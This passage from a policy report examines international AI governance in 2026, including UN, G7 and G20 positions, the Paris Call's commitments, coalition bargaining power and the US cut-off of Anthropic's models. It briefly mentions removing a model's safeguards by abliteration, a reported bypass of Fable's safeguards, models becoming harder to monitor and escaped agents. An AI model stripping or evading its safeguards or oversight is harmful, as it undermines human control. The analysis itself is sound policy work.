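The governments were further apart than their guests. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised five of their positions:

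- France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism.
- Britain wanted transparent companies and better protection against accidents.
- China called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause.
- Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, with any dialogue confined to governments and based on consensus.

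Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Since the United States and Russia both hold a veto and both want controls to remain national, the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules for developers soon. The meeting was a briefing, so members did not have to vote. It did make AI safety a recognised subject for the Council, and a government could cite that precedent to call an urgent meeting after a serious incident.

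Interest among other states is growing quickly. In the General Assembly's debate that month, delegations raised AI in 128 of 194 statements. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

### From Évian to Chapel Hill

On 17 June 2026, the heads of three frontier developers joined the G7 leaders for a private lunch in Évian and called for a coalition led by the United States to set AI rules and standards. A person familiar with the discussion told CNBC that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to leave China out. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards. Altman proposed a forum with "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartial analysis of abilities and risks, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

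The accounts of the lunch are second-hand, apart from a briefing that OpenAI gave to reporters. Standards can hardly be accepted globally if the coalition that writes them excludes China, and the accounts don't resolve this contradiction. Days earlier, the US government had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models. A coalition with agreed rules on access might also have helped the companies by making such orders less likely.

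The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, and their discussions touched on sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima reporting framework, which ministers had updated weeks before.

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan pointed out that this was an argument about procedure, since the United States was trying to prevent new rule-making bodies rather than proposing rules of its own. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

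In both their general statement and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers agreed to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. The principles list 24 aims for governments, most of them about funding research, bringing inventions to market and removing obstacles to their use. Ministers said they would apply existing laws where possible, make new rules only for problems those laws cannot handle, and consider what would be lost by delaying a technology. None of the 24 aims covers reporting AI incidents or giving outsiders access to a developer.

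Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the agreement a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). It is unclear exactly which countries agreed, because the text refers only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and does not name their countries. President Trump had said in 2025 that South Africa, a G20 member, would not be invited to the American meetings. China's vice-minister of commerce was present when the meeting issued its statement.

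Less than three months after the developers asked Washington to lead a group that would make rules, it led a much larger group in agreeing that each country should make its own. The US government does build AI coalitions for other purposes. At the Pax Silica summit in June, 34 countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach. The Chapel Hill wording does not rule out joint oversight, however. Ministers also said they would promote international standards and voluntary cooperation, and a government that wants common safety tests can cite both.

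### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The result was a declaration that states and companies signed together. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's version. The fullest list of signatories is in Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

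- Nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- Nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six states but ten companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only in Stanciuc's article. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions and two of the leading American developers signed. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is not listed.

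#### Evaluation

The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. Signatories recognised that the network of testing institutes could help make results comparable. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of tests and results.

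The signatories set no date for any of this and gave no organisation the job of running the collection. They also did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. That could make the promise much less valuable, since Anthropic removed from METR's report on the company most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

#### Responsibility

The strongest sentence in the declaration is in the second commitment, where signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But these are only the standards that national authorities set or recognise. The US government has no compulsory safety standards for frontier training, so this clause adds little to what Californian and European law already require of OpenAI and Anthropic.

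Governments accepted that their laws need to make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They did not promise to pass such laws. Developers went further in some places than in others:

- They committed to disclose what their models can do, along with the limitations and known risks.
- They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so they can go on choosing their evaluators.
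- They committed to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, a method of editing the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. They did not promise any particular response.
- They committed to work on a clear internal structure for managing risk, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

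The shutdown promise is the most valuable of these because it covers models that a company never sells, which the EU's AI Act may not. But companies did not say what would make them shut a model down, and they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. The promise would be fairly easy to test. A government could ask a company to shut down an internal model while inspectors watched and timed it.

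#### Information and warnings

The third commitment concerns information sharing and early warning. Signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious incidents and warning signs of them. They agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for doing this would help and what it might cover. A company that hides an incident would therefore go against the intent of the declaration without breaking a definite rule.

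Governments made one firm promise here, which was to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. A small country can set up such a channel on its own, and anyone can check whether it exists. These channels would be most useful in countries where frontier developers have staff, such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada.

#### CeSIA's objection

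The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) said that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that no AI system should do or that no one should use AI for. The Paris Call falls short of that goal. Its signatories set no level of danger at which development must stop, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

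A declaration with red lines might have had fewer signatures, though it is impossible to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have refused to sign. The wording suggests that negotiators weakened the text where they met resistance. Signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others, and the weaker verbs tend to appear where a promise would cost money or restrict a product. The text mentions earlier work, including the Seoul commitments and the separate "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but does not provide for a review of whether companies have kept their earlier promises.

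### The Manchester Compact

Three weeks after signing in Paris, Britain proposed taking similar ideas to the G20. The four principles the Prime Minister's Office set out for the Manchester Compact are easiest to judge by comparing them with the Paris text.

| Principle | What Paris signatories have already promised | What an agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Shutdown mechanisms, including for internal models | A test of whether monitoring works, and a rule for when to step in |
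| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Disclosure of known risks, but no duty to report incidents | A definition of an incident, a deadline and someone to receive the report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Support for outside evaluators where appropriate | A right of access that a developer cannot refuse |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | General aims on safe use and misuse | Something more specific, since nobody could verify this as it stands |

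The third principle would change the most. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly refused to give the British institute access to new models, and a G20 text that gave independent experts a right of access would make such refusals harder to defend. The first principle faces a technical obstacle. The institute has found that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, so a company could sign in good faith and still be unable to tell when its model was going wrong.

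Going through the G20 will be difficult because it works by consensus. Of the nine states that signed in Paris, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are G20 members in their own right. The other members include the United States, China and Russia. Britain also has to reconcile the Compact with the G20 ministers' statement from Chapel Hill, which the British government published on its website two days after the meeting and described as agreed. The Compact could respect national sovereignty if each government enforced common standards on its own developers, as in aviation. The standards would then be enforced on American companies only if the United States chose to do so.

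Burnham said that Britain would open the expertise of its AI Security Institute to other countries. A government with no testing institute could accept this offer whether or not the G20 agrees on a text.

### The American and Chinese positions

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. It instructed American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. The White House does not object to testing as such, since the plan also supported government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. Taken with the Chapel Hill texts and Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, the plan suggests that Washington will accept discussion, voluntary standards and tests that it runs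 itself, but not an international body with authority over American developers.

China is more favourable to international institutions, at least in principle. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, a description that fits the coalition proposed at Évian. At Chapel Hill, the vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards. He described openness as inherent in AI and as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Openness also serves Chinese companies commercially, since they win users abroad with open-weight models.

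China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai. China presents it as a partnership that helps countries build their own AI. Alongside the founding agreement in July 2026, Chinese officials published an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance. Tanner and colleagues reported that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and that some experts thought China had so far done more for other countries by releasing models than through diplomacy. The organization may give small countries training and technology, but it does not yet offer any oversight, and nothing announced so far would let it inspect a developer.

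China does more about AI risk at home than its diplomacy suggests. On 14 September 2026 the Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with a revised classification of risks. Experts at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said Chinese law already reflects the main risk categories in the international scientific reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take the risk of catastrophe seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

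The two positions have some common ground. Both governments accepted the Chapel Hill language on sovereignty, which fits both China's long-standing dislike of outside interference and American objections to global governance. The Center on International Cooperation also described a narrow deal between them on AI incidents as one of the developments of September 2026. The July experts had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific issue such as this one. Incidents are a sensible place to start because both sides benefit from warnings about an escaped agent, and neither has to reveal how it trains its models.

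### Public support for international rules

Governments that want stricter agreements can point to public opinion. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought that AI needs regulation. Asked about different kinds, 76 per cent expected international laws and regulation, and 69 per cent expected regulation by their national government. Respondents could support several kinds, so this does not mean that people would choose an international regulator over a national one.

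The questions also concerned AI in general, which for most people means chatbots, false images and decisions about jobs or loans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults that dealt more directly with frontier development. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, which is a reason to look carefully at how it worded the choices.

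Neither result measures how many people would accept what an agreement would require. Someone who wants international rules may still object to foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, or to losing access to a popular model because its developer refused to comply. The American figures do suggest that the US government's opposition to international oversight does not come from public enthusiasm for an AI race. A future administration could change the policy without having to persuade most voters that advanced AI needs limits.

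## The bargaining power of countries outside the United States and China

A coalition that wants to penalise a frontier developer has to withhold something the developer needs. Countries outside the United States and China supply much of what frontier AI depends on, including chip-making machines, most of the chips, paying customers, electricity, money and researchers. But governments have no legal means of withholding some of these, and withholding others would hurt the coalition before it hurt the developer.

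### Chips and the machines that make them

| Product | Main source | Approximate world share | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on chips | The Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | 100% | The Dutch government, by refusing export licences |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing | Japan | 90% | The Japanese government, in the same way |
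| Chips made to other companies' designs | Taiwan | 75% for one company, TSMC | Taiwan's government |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | South Korea | 80% in 2025 | The South Korean government |

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the machines' mirrors and lasers. TSMC's market share continued to grow, from 73 per cent in the first half of 2026 to 75 per cent in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung was second that quarter, with 6.4 per cent.

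US export law applies to many of these products. Under its foreign direct product rules, the Commerce Department can control some goods made abroad with American technology, and in 2020 it used these rules to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The rules cannot force a sale, so the Netherlands would break no American law if it refused to license the export of machines to a factory in Arizona. But ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the US government could halt production of the machines for everyone.

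A ban on new chipmaking machines would also take years to affect a developer, because factories would keep using the ones they have. Withholding chips would work much faster. However, Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, and South Korea hosts some 28,500 American troops, so neither government is likely to cut off American companies over AI safety.

The closest precedent is discouraging. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. The Korean companies found other suppliers, their government paid to develop domestic ones, and production continued. Japan eased the controls in 2023. ASML's machines would be far harder to replace, but any country that threatened to withhold them would give the United States a reason to try.

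Brookings therefore advised middle powers to treat their place in the supply chain as a reason for restraint on both sides, not as a means of pressure. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) similarly doubted that Washington could restrict its models for long while relying on its allies' components. On this view, the supply chain protects the allies from losing access to models more than it helps them discipline a developer. It could also help with verification, because manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea know how many AI chips and memory stacks they ship and could report those numbers to a chip registry without losing a sale.

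### Customers, power, money and people

Any government can set conditions for selling AI in its own market, as the EU has done. Governments are also large customers. According to Brookings, EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's output. Governments could require their AI suppliers to admit independent evaluators. World trade rules on public purchasing limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security, so a condition that applied to every supplier would be easier to defend than one aimed at American ones.

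Data-centre sites are valuable because developers are short of computing power. AI Frontiers noted that Anthropic limited paying customers' use at peak hours in March 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity until 2029. A country with spare electricity could offer a site on condition that the developer lets inspectors see what the chips are doing. The country would have to put this condition in the contract before construction, when the developer can still go elsewhere, so it could not ask for much. Europe is in a weak position to attract developers because of its high energy costs and slow planning. The host country's law applies to the building, but the US government can still refuse export licences for replacement chips.

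Money is the strongest bargaining tool some small countries have. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. A fund can ask for safety reports when a developer needs new capital. Selling shares it already owns has less effect, because somebody else buys them. Developers can also raise plenty of money in the United States, where private AI investment approached $286 billion in 2025, according to an estimate cited by Brookings.

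In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the coalition's strength because it includes people who, for example, left Canada twenty years ago for a career in California. A democracy cannot order such researchers home and can only offer them good jobs. Citation counts also reflect long academic careers more than recent experience of training large models.

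### What exclusion would cost a developer

Access to customers is probably the coalition's most usable source of bargaining power. If a hypothetical developer earned $60 billion a year, 30 per cent of it in the coalition, at a profit margin of 40 per cent, exclusion would cost it $7.2 billion a year in profit (60 × 0.3 × 0.4).

Suppose also that testing and reporting cost the developer $0.5 billion a year, and that each month of delay to its yearly new model costs $1 billion in profit worldwide. The costs are then as follows, in billions of dollars a year:

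| What the coalition requires | Cost of complying | Cost of exclusion | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports, with no delay | 0.5 | 7.2 | Comply |
| The same, with a three-month delay | 3.5 | 7.2 | Comply |
| The same, with a nine-month delay | 9.5 | 7.2 | Leave |

The developer would accept a delay of up to 6.7 months. A fine would have less effect. The EU can fine frontier developers up to 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for this developer. A company that expected one such fine a year would rather pay it than wait three months.

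Each percentage point of the developer's revenue that the coalition controls is worth $0.24 billion in profit. A small country with half a point could threaten a loss of only $0.12 billion, and the developer would leave that country's market rather than spend $0.5 billion on the tests. But a group with just over 2 per cent of revenue could insist on the tests, and one with about 15 per cent could insist on a three-month delay. Several small countries acting together might therefore obtain information, but they would need much larger partners to secure a delay.

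Exclusion costs a developer less if it is short of computing power, because it can sell the capacity that served the coalition to customers elsewhere. If it recovers half the lost profit this way, exclusion costs it $3.6 billion, barely more than complying with a three-month delay. A developer that believes it is in a race may also value time much more highly. If it values first place at $1 trillion, a delay that lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point costs it an expected $10 billion, and it would rather lose the coalition's customers.

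Coalition members would also lose if the developer left. Their companies and citizens pay $18 billion a year for the model. If it is worth $36 billion to them, their net loss is $18 billion, two and a half times the developer's loss. If they can switch to a rival's model that is 90 per cent as good at the same price, they lose $3.6 billion.

The coalition's threat to exclude a developer from its markets is credible when leaving would cost the developer more than complying, and when members would rather accept their own losses than give up the rule. In practice, members will accept those losses only if a developer that does comply offers a good substitute. Writing the exclusion into law also helps, because no minister has to order it over the objections of businesses. The threat works best against one company that refuses the rule while its competitors accept it. It is much weaker if all the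 American developers refuse together, or if the US government forbids them to comply.

Banning a model that a company only uses internally would not reduce the company's sales. To get such models inspected, coalition members would have to refuse all the company's products until it admitted inspectors. They would then lose access to every model the company sells, so having a substitute would be even more important.

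### The cut-off of June 2026

The US government showed its allies what losing access to an AI model means when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was already on sale, so this was closer to a recall than to the halted release described in early accounts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

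According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives its most likely basis as a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

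Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos again. Four days later, the department ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable gradually and said it could release Mythos to American organisations.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argued that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users voluntarily. When it decided to compel the company, the only legal tool immediately available was export control, which treats foreigners differently from Americans. This explanation fits the facts fairly well, but the allies still lost the models without warning or any say in the decision, on evidence that nobody showed them.

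The practical damage was uneven. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO gained access to Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. AI Frontiers judged the harm to most other work limited because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open-weight models remained available. It also expected the order to be temporary, partly because Anthropic needed its foreign staff to develop new models. The company's need for these researchers mattered even though no government had called them home.

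Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option" in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against partners, and began assessing the effect on European users. The EU's dependence extends far beyond two models. It relies on non-EU countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to official figures cited by Fortune (2026).

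The episode suggests that a coalition could bear excluding a single developer from its market, since most customers managed for 18 days without one company's best models. But they managed largely by switching to another American company, which the US government could have restricted in the same way.

### What Washington could do in return

Brookings expects the US government to react even to a carefully worded middle-power project. The government could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security guarantees to discourage countries from taking part. A coalition that excluded an American developer from its markets would give Washington more reason to take these steps.

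A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, suggests that the pressure could start earlier. The draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the American AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, a country that signs Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement, may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was probably China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but Brookings noted that the wording could also cover a coalition with no connection to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

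The scale of American investment also limits how much pressure losing a market would put on a company. Brookings put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion, about a hundred times the $7.2 billion in the example. A company with backing on that scale could bear the loss for several years if it expected a large enough reward. The loss would be harder to bear if the company had to explain it to shareholders every quarter, as Anthropic and OpenAI will once their shares trade publicly.

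### Building models together

Countries that cannot easily threaten an AI developer could try to build frontier models themselves. Abecassis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, proposed that middle powers do this jointly by pooling their computing power, energy, talent and data. The partnership would own its models, so no foreign government could withdraw them, and its members would have more weight in negotiations over AI rules.

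The economic argument for training a model together is that training costs the same however many people use the result, so countries save by sharing that cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Countries can write the book once together, and each can then pay for as many copies as it needs.

Abecassis and colleagues projected the following costs from past trends, in billions of dollars:

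| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These prices cover one run and one cluster and exclude salaries. A leading company may pay for several runs and clusters in a year. The projections could also be far too low. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

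The partnership would have a few core sites, since researchers work better in large groups, and would spread its other computing among the members. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed managers would make the daily decisions, because the project would fall behind if every government had to approve each step. Members could also share the cost of having experts label and clean data, which private developers now pay for separately. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggested that Sweden could bring low-carbon electricity, researchers and a strong technology sector, while other members supplied more of the chips.

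Computing power is the hardest part. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in known AI clusters, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. That would be enough for two runs of the size described earlier, each using 39,000 chips for 90 days, if the chips were used for nothing else. These countries could therefore carry out a single training run, but they could not keep up with the frontier, because a developer needs far more computing power for the experiments that lead to the next model.

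The clusters are also in different countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey pointed to distributed training, methods that let data centres in several places work on one model. Developers have not yet shown that the newest of these methods work at the scale of the largest models, and pooling Europe's chips would not increase their number. If the methods improve, they will also make inspection harder, because a state could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites.

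Europe's new capacity is already behind schedule. Abecassis and colleagues assumed the EU would have five large data centres, called gigafactories, with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, for up to seven sites, and expects the first to start operating around mid-2028. Public and private funding should total €30 billion (about $35 billion). At the projected 2028 price, that would buy only one leading cluster, and the EU intends to divide the money among all the sites.

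A partnership would still depend on Washington because its chips would in practice be American designs, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, has the same weakness because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The partnership would not risk losing a finished model overnight, but the US government could still prevent it from training the next one.

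### Whether a joint project would add another racer

The main safety objection to a multinational frontier AI project is that it would add a competitor, which usually increases the danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The project would also be another target for thieves, with staff and computers in several countries, and its success could lead the United States and China to hurry.

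Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey came closest to answering this objection, arguing that a partnership of democracies would have different aims from companies in a short-term contest. It might put more value on models that governments can trust with sensitive work. Its members would decide how to train and test their models, whereas countries that buy access to foreign models have no influence over this. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conceded that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default". Abecassis and colleagues hoped that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push private companies to improve their practices.

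This reply depends on members adopting rules before they start. They could promise not to train anything more capable than the best model already in use elsewhere, so that their training would add little to the race. But Abecassis and colleagues argued that only models able to compete at the frontier would free members from dependence, so a partnership that kept this promise would give up part of its purpose. Governments that had spent tens of billions to catch up would also be reluctant to stop just behind the leader.

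A less ambitious justification for a joint developer is that it would give the coalition AI development of its own to restrain. The developer could be the first to admit foreign inspectors and show that this is possible without losing its secrets. Coalition members could also offer to pause the project if the American and Chinese developers paused theirs. This offer would be more valuable the closer the project came to the frontier, but getting closer would also intensify the race.

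### Doubts about scale

Brookings warns that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for another general-purpose model. It proposes concentrating joint action on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers care about both price and who controls the technology. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and the most plausible European and national funds can supply only tens of billions.

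Europe has had one great success with this kind of project, the aircraft maker Airbus, and one notable failure, the planned European cloud Gaia-X. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering a product, and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. An AI partnership created by a declaration would probably resemble Gaia-X.

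Forethought went further and did not recommend that middle powers develop frontier models, because it thought they would struggle to catch up. It preferred that they build factories, robots and semiconductor plants, which powerful AI would need, so that they still had something to trade once the United States had pulled ahead. This would preserve their economic bargaining power, but they would have a say in how models are trained only if they asked for it in return.

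In March, Chatham House (2026) judged that the political economy of AI made global coordination close to impossible, and that middle powers were struggling with a widening gap in capacity. It advised states to plan what they would do after an AI crisis. In October, it urged Britain to help middle powers work together. These positions are compatible, because a coalition without the United States or China may well agree on common tests and conditions of sale long before it could make either government slow down.

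## How small countries have shaped the international agenda

A country with little power to withhold chips or market access can still propose a text, host a conference or chair a negotiation. Small countries have started treaties on nuclear weapons, international crimes and cluster munitions this way. In September 2026, Norway and Finland tried something similar with frontier AI.

### Three treaties that small countries started

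In October 1958, when only three countries had nuclear weapons, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to study the danger that more would get them. The main paragraph of his draft won 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained. Aiken withdrew the draft and came back each year with new wording. In 1959 the United States voted for his resolution and the Soviet Union abstained, because the text would have let a nuclear power keep weapons on an ally's territory. In 1960 he added a request that the nuclear powers refrain from spreading the weapons while they negotiated, and this time the Soviet Union voted in favor and the United States abstained. In 1961 he dropped that request, and the Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously.

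The 1961 resolution contains the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear states would not hand over their weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. But the American and Soviet governments wrote most of the treaty, in a Geneva committee that Ireland was not on. They had their own reasons to want it, such as China's first nuclear test in 1964. Ireland had given them wording that nearly everyone had already accepted. Aiken was the first to sign the treaty, in 1968.

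UN lawyers drafted plans for an international criminal court in the early 1950s, but the General Assembly shelved them. According to *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024), the politician Arthur Robinson set up a foundation in 1972 to promote such a court, and proposed it to the Assembly in 1989 as prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. He presented the court as a way to prosecute international drug traffickers, which small Caribbean countries had trouble doing. The Assembly passed the question to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which produced a draft statute in 1994.

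Meanwhile, the Security Council had created a special court for the wars in Yugoslavia, and a group of like-minded governments had begun to push for a permanent one. At the conference in Rome in 1998, Norway moved that delegates take no action on late amendments from India and the United States. Large majorities agreed, and the conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7. The court cannot try drug trafficking, the crime for which Trinidad and Tobago had first proposed it.

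Norway led the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode and kill civilians later. In November 2006, governments meeting in Geneva, where any one of them could block a decision, failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister and now its prime minister, invited interested governments to Oslo. Forty-nine governments came in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. A core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru developed the text at meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In May 2008, 107 states adopted it in Dublin. To keep the support of NATO members, the negotiators let parties to the treaty fight alongside allies that still use the weapons.

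| Treaty | First move | Opened for signature | In force | Large powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish draft, 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | India, and until 1992 China and France |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Trinidad and Tobago's motion, 1989 | 1998 | 2002 | The United States, China, Russia and India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Norwegian conference, 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | The United States, China, Russia and India |

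### How the campaigns worked

Each campaign began with a narrow request. Aiken asked for a study, Robinson for legal advice and Støre for a promise to finish by a certain date. A government could agree to any of these without accepting the whole treaty in advance. Each country also found partners outside its region early and made sure someone was responsible for the next draft.

Lupel and colleagues argue that small countries may also have an advantage as chairs because other governments find them less threatening. Singapore, for example, presided over the negotiations on the law of the sea. But a chair needs to know the subject, and a small foreign ministry can master only a few. Costa Rica specialised in small arms and went on to lead the talks that produced the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Between 2003 and 2010, Switzerland made twenty submissions to the bodies supporting a negotiation on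 genetic resources. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, made up for their small delegations in climate talks by agreeing on core positions and pursuing them through different channels.

These examples come from a project that Singapore supported and other small states co-hosted, and most of them are successes, so they show that the methods can work but not how often. Lupel and colleagues also describe some disappointments. Nicaragua won a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1986 but never received the reparations. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014, and the court dismissed the cases.

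More basically, treaties that leave out the major powers do not bind them. By the end of 2023 the members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, but that same year the United States, which never joined, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Members can also leave. Norway hosted the final negotiations on the treaty banning landmines in 1997, but Finland, Estonia and Latvia left it around the end of 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

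The ban on cluster munitions did some good without the largest powers because many of the countries that joined had stocks to destroy. A similar treaty on frontier AI would leave nearly all development untouched, because the developers are in countries that would probably not join. Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is therefore a more useful precedent. It prepared an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union could take over when they wanted one. But its success depended on both powers wanting an agreement, and the United States currently rejects global governance of AI.

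### How Norway and Finland assembled the Call

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk also warned about the pace of development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that these warnings had led Støre to contact other governments. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

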